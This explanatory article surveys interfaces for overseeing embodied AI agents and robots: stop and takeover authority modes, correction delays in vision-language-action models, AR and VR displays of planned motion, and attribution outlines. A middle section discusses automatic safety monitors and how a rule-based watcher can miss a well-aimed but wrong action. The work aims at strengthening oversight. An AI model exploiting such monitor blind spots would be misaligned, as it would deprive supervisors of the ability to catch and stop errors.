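# Interfaces for human oversight of embodied AI agents in three-dimensional environments

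## What a person needs in order to oversee an agent that acts in space

An embodied AI agent is an AI system that perceives a physical or simulated three-dimensional space and acts in it through a body, such as a robot arm, a walking machine, a car or a figure in a simulator. Overseeing such an agent means inspecting what it does or is about to do, and being able to redirect, correct or stop it. People do this through an interface made up of displays (camera pictures, maps, graphics laid over the scene, sound, vibration) and controls (a stop button, a joystick, a spoken instruction, a pair of handles that move the robot's arms). Engineers worked on such interfaces for undersea vehicles and spacecraft long before neural networks could steer a robot from camera images. Newer machines need less driving, so more of the person's job is noticing when the machine is moving wrongly.

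A two-armed robot clearing a table might be told to remove the empty cup but instead reach for the full cup of coffee beside it. A supervisor has about two seconds between when the arm's path visibly diverges from the path to the empty cup and when its fingers close. In that time, they have to see where the gripper is heading, recall which cup the instruction meant, and do something that takes effect before contact. The robot's telemetry, the measurements it reports about itself, helps little because joint angles and motor forces look much the same on the way to either cup. *Spotter* (2026), a paper on having a second AI model watch a robot at work, lists reaching for the wrong object among the errors that telemetry does not reveal.

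### Driving, supervising and reviewing

Teleoperation most commonly means that a person directly controls a robot's movements from a distance. A supervisor who moved the arm this way would choose the cup themselves but have no hands free for anything else. Under supervisory control, the person sets goals, watches while the machine runs its own control loop, and steps in when necessary. Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at MIT, did much to develop the idea. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) examined it for the arms and sensors of remote-controlled submersibles. A later survey, *Teleoperation, telerobotics and telepresence*, treats supervisory control as a kind of teleoperation, so the older literature uses "teleoperation" both for direct control alone and for a broader category that includes supervisory control.

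*Telerobotics* (1995), a National Research Council chapter that follows Sheridan's account, gives the supervisor five functions: planning the work, teaching it to the machine, monitoring the execution, intervening, and learning from the result. At the table, planning and teaching ended with the instruction about the empty cup. The supervisor is now monitoring and may have to intervene. According to the chapter, the supervisor can do this by adjusting a parameter while the automation keeps running, reprogramming the machine after it reaches a normal stopping point, taking over by hand, or aborting. Reprogramming doesn't help while the arm is in mid-reach. Taking over can mean controlling everything directly for a while (traded control) or controlling only some variables (shared control), as when a person guides the hand and the robot regulates its grip.

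Supervising a machine is worthwhile for tasks of moderate difficulty. A very simple task is faster to do by hand, because instructing the machine takes some minimum amount of time, and a very complex one may be impossible to specify in instructions. The National Research Council found little research on how supervisors intervene, compared with how they plan or monitor, and called the reasons "elusive". That finding is three decades old, but the gap is still worth watching for, because displays are easier to study than interventions.

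Reviewing an agent's actions after the fact can improve its next attempt, but it cannot prevent damage the agent has already done. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues against relying on such review because people who check only an agent's outputs miss errors, and nobody can list every possible failure in advance and test for it. Somebody therefore has to judge the agent's actions while it performs them. The paper's argument concerns AI agents in general, but it applies more strongly to machines that can break things.

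### What the supervisor may do

A person can intervene only where the system gives them the authority. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a software layer between the agent and the robot. The layer checks each of the agent's proposed actions against explicit rules, monitors its execution, and can pause it, stop it, roll it back or hand control to a person. It supports five modes of human authority, which can be set according to the risks of the deployment.

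| Authority mode | What the person may do | With two seconds left before the wrong cup |
|---|---|---|
| Approval required | Confirm an action before it starts | Too late; useful earlier, if the request showed which cup |
| Approval on escalation | Confirm only high-risk actions that the system refers to a person | Useful only if something flags this reach |
| Interrupt enabled | Pause or stop at any time | Possible, if the person is watching |
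| Takeover enabled | Assume direct control | Possible, though more realistic after a stop |
| Review only | Inspect the record afterwards | Too late |

In the example, then, the supervisor can realistically only interrupt the agent, or take over if their hands are already on the controls. Approval is less safe than it looks. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, a critical review of agents that act on the world, point out that a user who approves a high-level plan cannot catch an error in its details. The supervisor would have approved "Clear the empty cup" because it is a good plan.

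Approval on escalation depends on an automatic watcher. In the model of Qin and colleagues, the watcher detects a violation with probability *s* at each check, so *k* independent checks catch it with probability 1 − (1 − *s*)^*k*. With *s* = 0.6, three checks would catch about 94 per cent of violations. But if the watcher's rules cover only force, speed and forbidden zones, a gentle, well-aimed reach for the wrong cup breaks none of them. Then *s* is close to zero, and further checks add almost nothing. In the paper's simulated test, the watcher detected 61.3 per cent of violations, but Qin and colleagues had set its average sensitivity to 60 per cent. The result therefore mostly reflects that assumption and is weak evidence about detectors on a real robot.

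*Spotter* addresses this gap with a watcher that can see the scene. A small local program screens each batch of movements and forwards suspicious stretches to a vision-language model, an AI model that takes both images and text. The robot keeps working while the model checks them and pauses if it confirms an error. Such a watcher might flag the full cup and give the supervisor more than two seconds, but only if the local program forwards the reach.

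### Seeing where things are and where they are going

Before acting, a supervisor needs what is usually called situation awareness. Mica Endsley's model of it, which *Physiological sensing for situational awareness* describes as having become dominant in fields from aviation to human–robot interaction, has three levels. Perception is noticing the relevant elements, such as two cups, a moving gripper and a second arm. Comprehension is understanding what they mean together, here that the gripper is approaching a cup the instruction did not cover. Projection is anticipating what comes next, here that the fingers will close within a second or so and the coffee may spill over the other arm. A sharp camera picture supports perception well, but the person may still have to work out the rest under time pressure.

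Predictor displays, developed for links with long delays, do part of the projection for the operator by showing a computer model of the robot moving ahead of the real one. The National Research Council reports that they cut task time by as much as half under ideal conditions. One of these conditions is that the robot hardly interacts with outside objects that the model leaves out. A cup or other small object that can be knocked about violates this condition unless cameras or other sensors keep the model up to date.

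A further difficulty is that every position is relative to a coordinate frame, meaning an origin and a set of axes. The robot's base, its gripper, each camera, the room and the supervisor all have their own frames. Suppose the robot measures *x* metres forward from its base and *y* metres to its left, and a full cup stands at *x* = 0.6, *y* = 0.2. A supervisor sits across the table, 1.2 metres away, facing the robot. In the supervisor's frame, *x*′ = 1.2 − *x* and *y*′ = −*y*, so the cup is 0.6 metres ahead and 0.2 metres to the *right*. (In general, the conversion is a rotation followed by a shift, *p*′ = *Rp* + *t*; here the rotation is a half-turn.) An empty cup stands beside the full one, on the supervisor's left and the robot's right. If the supervisor says "Not the right one, the left one", the robot will go to the full cup unless the software interprets "left" in the supervisor's frame.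 A joystick has the same problem. The National Research Council cites the importance of aligning what operators see with what their hands feel, and mentions the worry about keyhole surgery, where the surgeon looks up at a monitor while working with instruments somewhere else.

An egocentric view comes from the agent's or observer's own position, while an exocentric view comes from outside, such as from above. A camera on the robot's wrist shows close detail of what is ahead of the gripper, but the empty cup may be out of view when comparing the two cups would help. An overhead camera keeps both cups and both arms in the picture but shows little about height. The National Research Council describes an early program that computed a viewpoint showing side-on the distances from the gripper to its goal and to the two nearest obstacles. The program was useful in experiments, but operators who needed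 to change the view often preferred to set it themselves.

The same views can reach the person in several ways. An ordinary screen shows them flat and leaves the supervisor free to look round the room. Virtual reality (VR) uses a headset to replace the user's surroundings with a rendered or transmitted scene, so a supervisor elsewhere can lean over a copy of the table. Augmented reality (AR), which many authors call mixed reality, adds graphics to the user's view of the real surroundings through a headset, phone or video overlay. An AR display might draw a ring round the cup that the gripper is heading for. Operators of remote manipulators already had such overlays in the early 1990s, including highlighted zones where a collision was imminent, virtual tape measures and lines connecting the gripper to its target. All of these overlays depend on registration, the alignment of the graphics with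 the real image, because a ring that is off by the width of a cup marks the wrong cup.

### Why a correction takes effect late

The table-clearing robot runs a policy, the function (usually a neural network) that turns an agent's observations into actions. In many recent robots the policy is a vision-language-action model, or VLA, which takes camera images and a verbal instruction and outputs robot actions. One part of the network encodes the images and words, and another predicts the next movements. OpenVLA, an openly available VLA with 7 billion parameters, learned from 970,000 recorded robot episodes. Zhu and Cai note that such a model may produce short sequences of motor actions without helping to decide when the task should stop. Other software or a person then has to make that decision.

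Large networks are slow to run, so a VLA usually predicts a batch of movements, called an action chunk. In an example from *VLALagBench* (2026), a study of how such delays affect robots, the policy predicts ten actions, the robot carries out five, and a new chunk replaces the remaining five. Each chunk is based on a single observation, so if somebody moves a cup after the camera image is taken, the arm can keep moving towards where the cup was. *Barrier-Constrained Guidance For Real-time Asynchronous VLA Execution* (2026) aims to reduce this problem. Many systems compute the next chunk while the robot is still carrying out the old one, as *FASTER* (2026) explains. This removes the pauses between chunks, but the arm relies on the older observation until the new chunk is ready.

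Suppose a supervisor says "the other cup" to a robot that carries out *r* actions a second and *h* actions per chunk, and whose network needs the time of *d* actions to compute a new chunk. An instruction that arrives just before the policy takes its next observation waits only for the computation, which takes *d*/*r* seconds. One that arrives just after must also wait for the following observation, so it takes effect after about (*h* + *d*)/*r* seconds. At an assumed ten actions a second, with *h* = 5 and *d* = 2, the delay is between 0.2 and 0.7 seconds. With *h* = 20, a value that *When to Switch* (2026) uses in one of its simulated tests, the delay can reach 2.2 seconds. These figures don't include the supervisor's own reaction time.

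Designers can shorten the executed part of the chunk so that the robot replans more often. *What Makes a VLA Reactive?* (2026) explains that frequent replanning can make the robot more responsive, but it requires more computation and produces more joins between separately generated movements. Visual feedback cannot correct errors that build up within a long chunk, and *Dynamic Execution Commitment of Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports that success rates fall severely as the executed part grows. Shortening that part can therefore improve performance as well as allow quicker correction. The supervisor, however, sees only a smoothly moving arm and cannot tell from the picture whether the movement still responds to the camera.

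Stopping a robot is faster than redirecting it if the stop button acts directly on the motors, because this avoids the network delay. Zhu and Cai want emergency stops to be independent of the model for any device that an AI agent can command. Taking over from a running vision-language-action (VLA) model is harder than either, because the positions of the person's hands and the robot's arms have to match.

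### How this differs from reading a log

Much of the work on overseeing AI agents concerns software agents. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) studies how people locate errors in the work of agents that operate a computer. Such an agent leaves a sequence of separate steps, which a person can read slowly, reread, and compare with the request. A robot arm's motion is continuous, with no natural breaks in which a person can catch up. A written entry such as "grasp cup" would be the same for both cups, so it would not reveal an error of about ten centimetres in where the arm reached.

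Physical actions are often harder to undo than software actions, though a sent message or a cancelled booking can also be hard to take back. A programmer can often reverse a coding agent's change with one command, but one command can't undo spilt coffee, a dropped object or a collision. Qin and colleagues therefore treat rollback on a robot as a new physical action that has to restore a safe state. Even stopping the robot isn't enough if its gripper has already lifted a cup, because the cup still has to be dealt with. Zhu and Cai describe systems that ask a person only after an irreversible step as offering "notification rather than control".

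Simulation restores many of the advantages of reading a log. A researcher can pause the robot as its fingers open, replay the reach, and move the camera to any point. The simulator also holds the ground truth, including which cup was full, where each object stood to the millimetre, and when the path first went wrong. On a real table, somebody would have to reconstruct all this from video. Simulators also make rare or dangerous mistakes repeatable, so thirty people can face the identical error. But they provide these advantages by leaving out parts of the real task. The National Research Council contrasted the noisy, partial sensors of real telerobots with virtual sensors that can have an all-seeing view, and Zhu and Cai consider it a mistake to forget which uncertainties the simulator removed. Being able to pause also removes the two-second limit, which is the hardest part of the supervisor's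 job.

### Judging whether oversight works

A supervisor who has a stop button may still not press it in time. Zhu and Cai propose that evaluations of oversight measure detection, the quality of the intervention, time, mental load and the outcome of recovery. They offer these as a standard for future studies and have not tested an interface against them, but the measures are easy to apply to the table example. Detection is whether the supervisor notices that the arm is going for the full cup. Quality is whether the response fits the error, such as stopping the arm or redirecting it to the empty cup rather than grabbing the controls and knocking both over. Time runs from the first visible sign of the error until the arm changes course, so it includes the policy's delay as well as the person's. Recovery is whether the robot ends in a safe state with the right cup in the rack.

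Researchers often measure mental load with a questionnaire such as the NASA Task Load Index, on which people rate the mental, physical and time demands of a task, their effort and frustration, and how well they think they did. Mental load also affects how many machines one person can watch. Low scores are desirable, but a bored supervisor who has stopped watching might report them too, which is a reason to measure error detection as well. Measuring detection also requires counting false alarms, because a supervisor who stops the agent every time it reaches for a cup would catch every wrong choice but prevent it from clearing the table.

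## Drawing a robot's planned motion in the room before it moves

The supervisor at the table had only about two seconds because nothing showed which cup the robot would take until the arm was moving. Some robots compute a whole movement before they start it, so a display can show the movement while the arm is still at rest. The person can then take as long as they need to judge whether the arm would hit something or end at the wrong cup.

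*Communicating and controlling robot arm motion intent through mixed-reality head-mounted displays* (Rosen, Whitney and colleagues, 2019) describes such a display for Baxter, a two-armed industrial robot. The user wears a HoloLens, Microsoft's AR headset, and sees the arm's future positions as blue virtual arms in the real workspace. The group published a first version of this early work in 2017, when the headset was new. The robot used a conventional motion planner rather than a learned policy.

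### From a plan to a picture

The user first has to align the headset's coordinate frame with the robot's. When the program starts, a life-size virtual Baxter appears, and the user moves it with hand gestures until it coincides with the real one. The virtual robot's final position and rotation determine the conversion between the two frames, which is the *R* and *t* of the formula given earlier.

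Next, the user places a virtual gripper where the robot's hand should end up and says "plan". The headset sends this goal to MoveIt, a widely used motion-planning program, which computes a path from the arm's current position. MoveIt returns the path as a list of times and joint angles, (*t*₁, *q*₁), (*t*₂, *q*₂) and so on, where each *q* holds one angle per joint. People can't read a path out of joint angles, so the software uses a geometric model of the robot to convert them into the position of every part of the arm at each moment. If a point on the elbow is at *f*(*q*) in the robot's frame, the headset draws it at *R f*(*q*) + *t*.

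Rosen and colleagues settled on drawing the path as a sparse trail of arms, shaded from light to dark to show the direction of travel. They also considered an animation, which was easy for the headset to render, but people had to watch it several times to check the whole movement. Drawing only the gripper's path would have left out the elbow, which can also hit things, and drawing every position of the arm looked cluttered.

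The user can walk around this trail and say "move" if it looks safe. If it doesn't, the user can ask for another plan or change the goal. MoveIt's search is partly random, so a repeated request will almost certainly produce a different path. The new path may not be better, because the user can't tell the planner what was wrong with the last one. If a vase is missing from the planner's model of the room, the next path may go through it too.

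Qin and colleagues would classify drawing the planned motion first as approval before an action starts. It largely avoids Zhu and Cai's objection to approving high-level plans, because the person sees details such as which cup the trail of drawn arms ends at.

### How well people judged the drawn path

Rosen and colleagues tested the display on 32 novices, each of whom tried all three interfaces. Participants judged whether 14 arm movements over a table would hit the blocks stacked on it. Half of the movements would, though nobody told the participants that. With the first interface, they watched the real arm move and pressed a button to stop it if they expected a collision. The second was a monitor that showed the trail of arms and a depth camera's picture of the table, and participants changed the viewpoint with a mouse and keyboard. The third was the headset, which drew the same trail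 over the real table. The arm stayed still while participants used the monitor and the headset.

The group's earlier version of the paper, *Communicating Robot Arm Motion Intent Through Mixed Reality Head-mounted Displays* (2017), gives these averages:

| | Real arm and stop button | Monitor | Headset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 60% | 66% | 76% |
| Sensitivity, *d*′ | 0.82 | 0.94 | 1.79 |
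| Time per judgement | not comparable | 19.4 s | 12.0 s |
| Workload (0 to 100) | 37.1 | 42.3 | 35.4 |
| "I could accurately predict collisions" (1 to 7) | 4.1 | 3.4 | 5.3 |

Sensitivity, *d*′, corrects for people's tendency to favour one answer, such as always predicting a collision. It is calculated as *d*′ = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate), where *z* converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve. A person who favours neither answer and has a *d*′ of 1.79 catches about 81 per cent of collisions and wrongly rejects about 19 per cent of safe paths. At a *d*′ of 0.94, the figures are about 68 and 32 per cent.

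The headset was significantly more accurate than both alternatives. The monitor showed the same plan but did not reliably beat watching the arm, and many participants found moving its viewpoint cumbersome. So the benefit seems to come from seeing the path in place and being able to walk round it, more than from seeing the path at all. The headset also cut the time per judgement by 38 per cent compared with the monitor. (The 2017 abstract says 62 per cent, which doesn't fit the paper's own times.)

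Even with the headset, about one judgement in four was wrong. Participants faced no penalty for mistakes and were told to be quick as well as accurate, so a careful supervisor might do better. But someone supervising a working robot would rarely see a path that leads to a collision, and might stop looking closely. Practice also weakens the comparison with the stop button, because participants always used the button first and then saw the same 14 movements on both displays. Practice doesn't explain the difference between the monitor and the headset, because half the participants used the monitor first and half used the headset first.

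The stop button scored slightly higher than the headset on a usability questionnaire, but the difference wasn't significant, and people using the button made the worst judgements. All 32 participants enjoyed the headset most. The movements were recordings, so participants couldn't ask for a new plan. The experiment therefore measured whether people notice a bad path, but didn't test whether they can get it replaced with a good one.

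### Goal, route and safety zone on a phone

Researchers at Bowling Green State University and NYU Tandon, New York University's engineering school, wrote an app that draws a mobile robot's plan over the camera view on an ordinary Android phone, so no headset is needed. NYU Tandon's *Seeing Through a Robot's Eyes* describes the app's three modes. One marks the robot's destination with a pushpin, another draws its route, and the third moves a virtual copy of the robot through the scene with a buffer zone around it to show where a collision could occur.

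The researchers showed 58 people these scenes and asked them where the robot was going, what the obstacles were, whether an object would get in its way, and which areas would stay safe to stand in. The questions followed an established test of the three levels of situation awareness. Participants averaged 86.5 per cent and did particularly well on obstacles and safe zones. More than 96 per cent separately reported that the app improved their understanding of the robot's intentions and their confidence in predicting its behaviour.

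Only the 86.5 per cent score measures what people understood, and it combines prediction with easier questions. Someone who sees a pushpin at the robot's destination can name the destination without predicting anything. The score doesn't show how much the app helped, because NYU Tandon describes no group that answered the same questions without the graphics, though it quotes one of the researchers as saying that the app can "substantially improve" awareness. Participants only answered questions, so the study can't show whether they would have stopped a robot in time.

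### Which graphics people choose when they supervise

A display of the plan can show much more than a path, and people want to see different things depending on how much the robot does itself. In *Human Preferred Augmented Reality Visual Cues for Remote Robot Manipulation Assistance* (Unni Krishnan, Lin and Li, 2023), 18 people used a remote robot arm to fetch an object from behind a box and put it in a container. They watched through a camera and chose which graphics to lay over the video. The table gives their final choices, with the number of participants who made each choice where the paper states it clearly.

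| Control mode | What the robot does itself | Motion | Obstacle | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | Nothing | Arrow at the gripper (13) | Surfaces it might hit (18) | Whether the gripper is well placed (18) |
| Assisted | Constrains the person's movements to avoid collisions and guide the grasp | Arrow for the person (15), path for the robot's intent (14) | Outline (11) | None (11) |
| Shared | Avoids obstacles, grasps and places | Path (12) | None (13) | Highlighted object |
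| Supervisory | The whole task | Path (16) | None (15) | None (14) |

As the robot took over more of the work, people switched from arrows that helped them steer to a path that showed what the robot would do. They also dropped the obstacle and target graphics because they expected the robot to handle obstacles and targets itself. This keeps the screen clear, but it removes a way to check the robot's perception, and checking is now the person's job. If the robot selected the full cup by mistake, a highlight on that cup would show the error at once. With only a path, the supervisor has to follow it to its end and compare the cups there.

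Participants in this experiment had little reason to want such a check, because the software located the object, the container and the obstacle by printed markers and was unlikely to mistake one for another. People would have more reason to check a robot that recognises cups with a neural network. Unni Krishnan and colleagues also recorded how far people moved the hand controller, as a sign of efficiency, and how wide their pupils became, as a sign of mental load. Neither measurement shows whether a graphic helps anyone catch a mistake.

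Participants first chose after watching a video, but with practice their choices often moved towards the set that five experienced operators had recommended. This suggests that designers shouldn't rely on opinions people form from a demonstration. However, participants made their final choices just after working with the recommended set, which may explain part of the agreement.

### A robot thirty metres away

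At a distance, virtual labels become small, fade into the background or face the wrong way. *fARfetch* (Fronk, Ye and colleagues, 2026) addresses this in an AR system for directing a four-legged robot outdoors. Whenever new graphics come into view, the headset sends a vision-language model a photograph of the scene and a description of each virtual object's colour, size, distance and angle. The model returns new colours, sizes and rotations. It adjusts all three together because turning a label, for example, can put it against a different background and spoil its contrast.

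Thirteen people stood 30.5 metres from a mock inspection site where room dividers hid part of the ground. They had to send the robot to a traffic cone on each side of the dividers while keeping it out of two squares marked with tape, which ordinary navigation software has trouble detecting. They took 101 seconds on average with the headset and 168 seconds with a map-based laptop program, a reduction of about 40 per cent (the abstract's "66%" is the increase in speed). They also reported less mental demand and frustration with the headset.

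The study gives no evidence that the graphics prevented errors, since only one participant let the robot into a taped square. It also doesn't isolate the effect of the automatic adjustments, because nobody tried the system with them switched off, though all 13 participants agreed that the colours were legible and 12 approved of the orientation. Users also drew the paths themselves, on a miniature 3D map, as commands to the robot. An overlay of such a path helps people check their own instructions, whereas Baxter's trail let them check a plan made by the software.

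### When the graphics are misplaced or hide the scene

Rosen and colleagues noticed that their overlay drifted by several centimetres over prolonged use. If the planned path clears a block by 2 centimetres but the overlay draws it 3 centimetres too far from the block, the user sees a comfortable gap of 5 centimetres. If the overlay is off by the same amount in the other direction, the user sees a collision and rejects a safe path. A supervisor can therefore trust a displayed gap only if it is wider than the overlay's likely error.

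A rotation error displaces graphics more at greater distances. One degree shifts a graphic by about 1.7 centimetres at 1 metre but by 53 centimetres at 30.5 metres, and participants in the outdoor study had to bring the robot within 50 centimetres of each cone. Fronk and colleagues align the headset's and robot's coordinate frames by having both devices detect the same printed marker. If *A* is the marker's position and orientation in the headset's frame and *B* is the same in the robot's frame, *AB*⁻¹ converts the robot's coordinates into the headset's. The inverse converts the user's waypoints into the robot's coordinates, so a poor alignment can send the robot to the wrong place as well as misplace the graphics. Users have one check, a translucent ring drawn at the robot's reported position. If the ring isn't around the real robot, the alignment is wrong, but users can't check this when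 the robot is behind a wall.

Graphics can also hide what the person needs to see. In *Exploring Augmented Reality Visualizations for Communicating Robot Intent in Robotic Ultrasound*, Schreiter, Tan and colleagues showed six people different graphics for an arm carrying a mock ultrasound probe. The participants complained that full-size virtual copies of the probe and a continuous ribbon along its path covered parts of the scene. They preferred small arrows, which show direction and leave gaps. But a less obtrusive graphic doesn't necessarily help people predict motion better. In an earlier comparison that Schreiter and colleagues cite, people anticipated an industrial robot's motion most accurately when the display showed a solid cylindrical volume.

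The HoloLens in the Baxter study also failed to hide virtual objects behind real ones. A virtual arm that should have been behind a block appeared in front of it, and the user had to step sideways to judge which was nearer.

One way to reduce clutter is to show graphics only when they matter. *RoboVisAR* (Lunding, Lunding and colleagues, 2024) presents a tool that lets people set such conditions without programming, for example to show a safety zone only when somebody comes close to the robot. That condition suits a worker beside the arm, but a supervisor across the room might never trigger the graphic, even if a colleague without a headset were standing inside the zone.

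### When the robot has no long plan

All these displays depend on the robot doing what the picture shows. For Baxter this is a reasonable assumption, because the trail and the movement come from the same list of joint angles. The main risk is that something in the workspace moves after the planner has finished. A learned policy may have no such list. In the earlier example, the robot carries out five of every ten predicted actions, at ten actions a second. A display could draw one second of motion, but only the first half-second would be certain to happen as drawn.

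Approving each movement in advance becomes impractical when a policy replans frequently. A policy that replans every half-second produces 20 chunks of motion in ten seconds. Participants in the Baxter study took 12 seconds on average to judge a path with the headset, so approving all 20 chunks at that pace would take four minutes. Each chunk would also be too short to show where the arm was going.

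A short preview can still help a supervisor who is ready to press stop. If the next prediction continues the same way, the preview shows the arm turning towards the full cup between half a second and a second before the real arm does. That would give the supervisor nearly three seconds at the table instead of two. If the predictions disagree, the drawn path may swing from one cup to the other. Smoothing this out would hide a useful warning that the policy could go either way. It would be better to draw the committed half-second as a solid line and the rest more faintly.

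A longer preview requires a forecast, which software can make by running the policy in a simulator or by predicting future camera images with a model and feeding them to the policy. Each predicted action then depends on predicted surroundings, so an early error can make all later predictions wrong. For instance, the forecast might show the gripper grasping a cup cleanly because it failed to predict that the gripper would knock the cup over first. The older predictor displays had the same weakness.

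Some of this uncertainty would remain even if a policy produced a rough path before its motor commands, because the display could draw the path but the commands might not follow it. Before relying on the drawing, a supervisor would need to know how far the real gripper usually ends up from the drawn one after one, two or five seconds. If the cups were ten centimetres apart and the typical error were eight centimetres, the supervisor couldn't tell from the drawing which cup the robot would take.

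## Showing in virtual reality which objects a learned policy responds to

When a learned policy plans only half a second of movement at a time, an interface can draw little of that movement in advance. It can instead show which nearby objects are affecting the robot's movements. If the full cup influenced the table-clearing arm more than the empty one did, an outline around the full cup might alert the supervisor before the arm's path did. *Immersive Explainability* (De Heuvel, Müller and colleagues, 2025) tests a display of this kind on a simpler machine, a simulated mobile robot that drives to a goal in a furnished room. The viewer wears a VR headset, stands near the robot, and sees white outlines around the objects that affect its speed, with thicker outlines for greater effects.

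### From laser distances to outlines

The robot senses obstacles with lidar, which measures distances using laser beams. The simulated sensor casts 360 rays in a horizontal circle. The software groups them into 15 sectors of 24 rays and keeps only the shortest distance in each sector. The policy is a small neural network that takes these 15 distances and the position of the goal, and outputs a forward speed and a turning speed. It learned by trial and error (reinforcement learning) in randomly arranged rooms, with a reward for reaching the goal and penalties for collisions, delays and passing too close to obstacles.

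An attribution score is a number that estimates how strongly one input influenced a policy's output. Of the several ways to calculate one, de Heuvel and colleagues chose the simplest, the gradient. For each distance *L*ᵢ, the software computes how much the commanded forward speed *v* would change if that distance changed slightly and all other inputs stayed the same:

*g*ᵢ = ∂*v*/∂*L*ᵢ

A positive score means that the robot slows down as an obstacle in that direction gets nearer, and a negative score means that it speeds up. A score near zero means that a small change in the obstacle's distance would hardly affect the robot's speed.

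The software then drops the sign and rescales the scores so that they run from 0 to 1 in every frame:

*w*ᵢ = (|*g*ᵢ| − min |*g*|) / (max |*g*| − min |*g*|)

The minimum and maximum are taken over all the readings in that frame. The table shows the calculation for an invented example with four readings instead of 15, each from a different object.

| Object | Raw score *g* | Without its sign | Rescaled score *w* | If the object were slightly closer |
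|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sofa | −0.6 | 0.6 | 0.625 | The robot would speed up |
| Plant | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | It would slow down very little |
| Chair | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.25 | It would slow down somewhat |
| Table | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 | It would slow down most |

For the sofa, the calculation is (0.6 − 0.1) / (0.9 − 0.1) = 0.625.

Finally, each object receives the highest score among the rays that hit it, and the thickness of its outline is proportional to that score. The match between scores and objects is fairly coarse. Three metres from the robot, a sector is about 1.25 metres wide, and the policy receives only the distance to the nearest thing in it. If the software gave every ray in a sector the same score, a plant farther away than a chair in the same sector would get the same outline as the chair, even though the plant has no effect on the policy.

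### How well people ranked the objects

The researchers showed 24 people 48 different scenes with five obstacles each. In a two-by-two within-subjects design, each participant saw 12 scenes with the outlines, 12 with the lidar rays, 12 with both and 12 with neither. The rays appeared as green lines that turned red when they hit something. Each participant saw the four combinations in a different order. In each scene the robot drove for three seconds and stopped, and the display stayed on for another second. Participants then ranked the five objects by their importance to the robot.

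De Heuvel and colleagues scored the rankings with Kendall's tau, which measures how well two rankings agree. Five objects form ten pairs. If *C* pairs are in the same order in both rankings and *D* pairs are in the opposite order, then *τ* = (*C* − *D*)/10. Identical rankings score 1, reversed rankings score −1, and guessing scores 0 on average.

The mean *τ* was 0.52 with the outlines and 0.42 without them, a statistically significant difference. If there are no ties, the number of pairs ordered correctly is 10 × (1 + *τ*)/2, which is about 7.6 of the ten pairs with the outlines and 7.1 without, a gain of about one pair in every two scenes. Guessing would get five pairs right on average, so participants did about two pairs better than guessing even without the outlines, probably by choosing objects that were close to the robot or in its way.

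Only the outlines significantly improved the rankings, but participants felt just as well informed by the lidar rays. On a seven-point scale of how well they felt they could perceive, understand and predict the robot's behaviour, they averaged 4.6 with neither graphic, 5.5 with either one alone, and 5.6 with both. Only the rays significantly increased how plausible the displayed information seemed. Neither graphic significantly changed ratings of how far the display helped people trust the robot to the right degree (trust calibration).

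### What the ranking score measures

The "correct" ranking came from the same scores that set the thickness of the outlines, so participants who saw the outlines were shown the answer. De Heuvel and colleagues themselves call the improvement "expected". The ranking task measures whether people can read the display. Participants could do so only partly, perhaps because similar thicknesses are hard to tell apart. Some hidden objects also tied at zero, which affects tau.

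The researchers conclude that the outlines improved people's understanding of which objects mattered to the policy. This conclusion assumes that the scores describe the policy correctly, which the ranking task can't test. Suppose the software drew outlines of random thickness and marked participants against the same random numbers. People could still read the outlines, but without them they would get only five pairs out of ten right on average, because no rule of thumb predicts random numbers. Outlines that explained nothing about the robot could therefore appear to help even more than the ones in the real study did.

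A better test would ask people to predict what the robot does. Participants could see a paused scene and say whether the robot would speed up or slow down if the chair were half a metre closer. The researchers could then move the chair and run the policy to get the correct answer. To test oversight, they could also include a policy with a known fault, such as ignoring obstacles on one side, and see whether the outlines help people find the fault.

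All four conditions used the headset, so the study also can't show whether VR helped. The same group compared VR with a screen in separate work on how people rate a robot's behaviour.

### What the outlines leave out

Without the sign, the sofa in the example looks like an ordinary obstacle. Its outline is thicker than the chair's, so a viewer would probably think the robot is being more careful around it, when the robot would actually speed up if the sofa were closer. De Heuvel and colleagues dropped the sign because they considered a score's size far more important, and most scores in their scenes were positive or close to zero. A negative score may also be harmless, for instance if the obstacle is behind the robot. But a supervisor should be able to see when an obstacle ahead makes the robot speed up, and a second outline colour would be enough to show it.

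Rescaling every frame hides how strong the influences are overall. Scores of −0.006, 0.001, 0.003 and 0.009 give exactly the same outlines as the tabulated scores, although the robot's speed is a hundred times less sensitive to the obstacles. An outline can also thicken when nothing about its object has changed. If the table's score fell from 0.9 to 0.6, the sofa's rescaled score would rise from 0.625 to 1. A fixed scale based on many scenes would prevent this, but most outlines would be thin because most raw scores are close to zero.

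The scores also cover only forward speed, because de Heuvel and colleagues judged that explaining speed and turning together would be too complex for this study. An object that makes the robot swerve without slowing down may therefore get no outline. A gradient also describes only the effect of a small change. If a box ahead has already stopped the robot, moving the box by a centimetre may make no difference, so the box can score close to zero even though it caused the stop.

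### Checks on gradient explanations

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) introduced two tests for methods that highlight the important parts of an image. The tests check whether a method's attribution scores depend on the model they are supposed to explain. One replaces the model's learned parameters with random ones, and the other trains the model on shuffled labels. In both cases the highlighted areas should change. Plain gradients, the method behind the outlines, passed. Guided BackProp, a related method, failed, so its pictures could look convincing without reflecting what the model had learned.

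Passing both tests is only a minimum requirement. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that a method can pass them and still be uninformative for a person's intended task. The results also depend on the images chosen. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) repeated the randomisation test on specially designed tasks, and Guided BackProp passed as well. As that paper acknowledges, the underlying difficulty is that nobody knows what the correct highlighting is.

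The finished display could fail the test even if the gradient passes it. A navigation network with random parameters would have different gradients, but the rescaling would still give at least one reading a score of 1, so a viewer might see an equally strong outline around a piece of furniture.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* also describes a test that starts from a blank or blurred input and adds features in order of their scores. If the scores are right, the model's output should quickly approach its original value. Researchers could start with an empty room, add the furniture with the thickest outline first, and check whether the first one or two objects account for most of the change in the robot's speed.

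### Reading and steering the inside of a VLA

The navigation policy has only 17 inputs, while a VLA has far more. A map of the important pixels in a VLA's camera images may show that the robot is responding to a cup without showing what the robot is about to do with it. Researchers have therefore started to examine activations, the numbers that each layer of a network computes and passes to the next.

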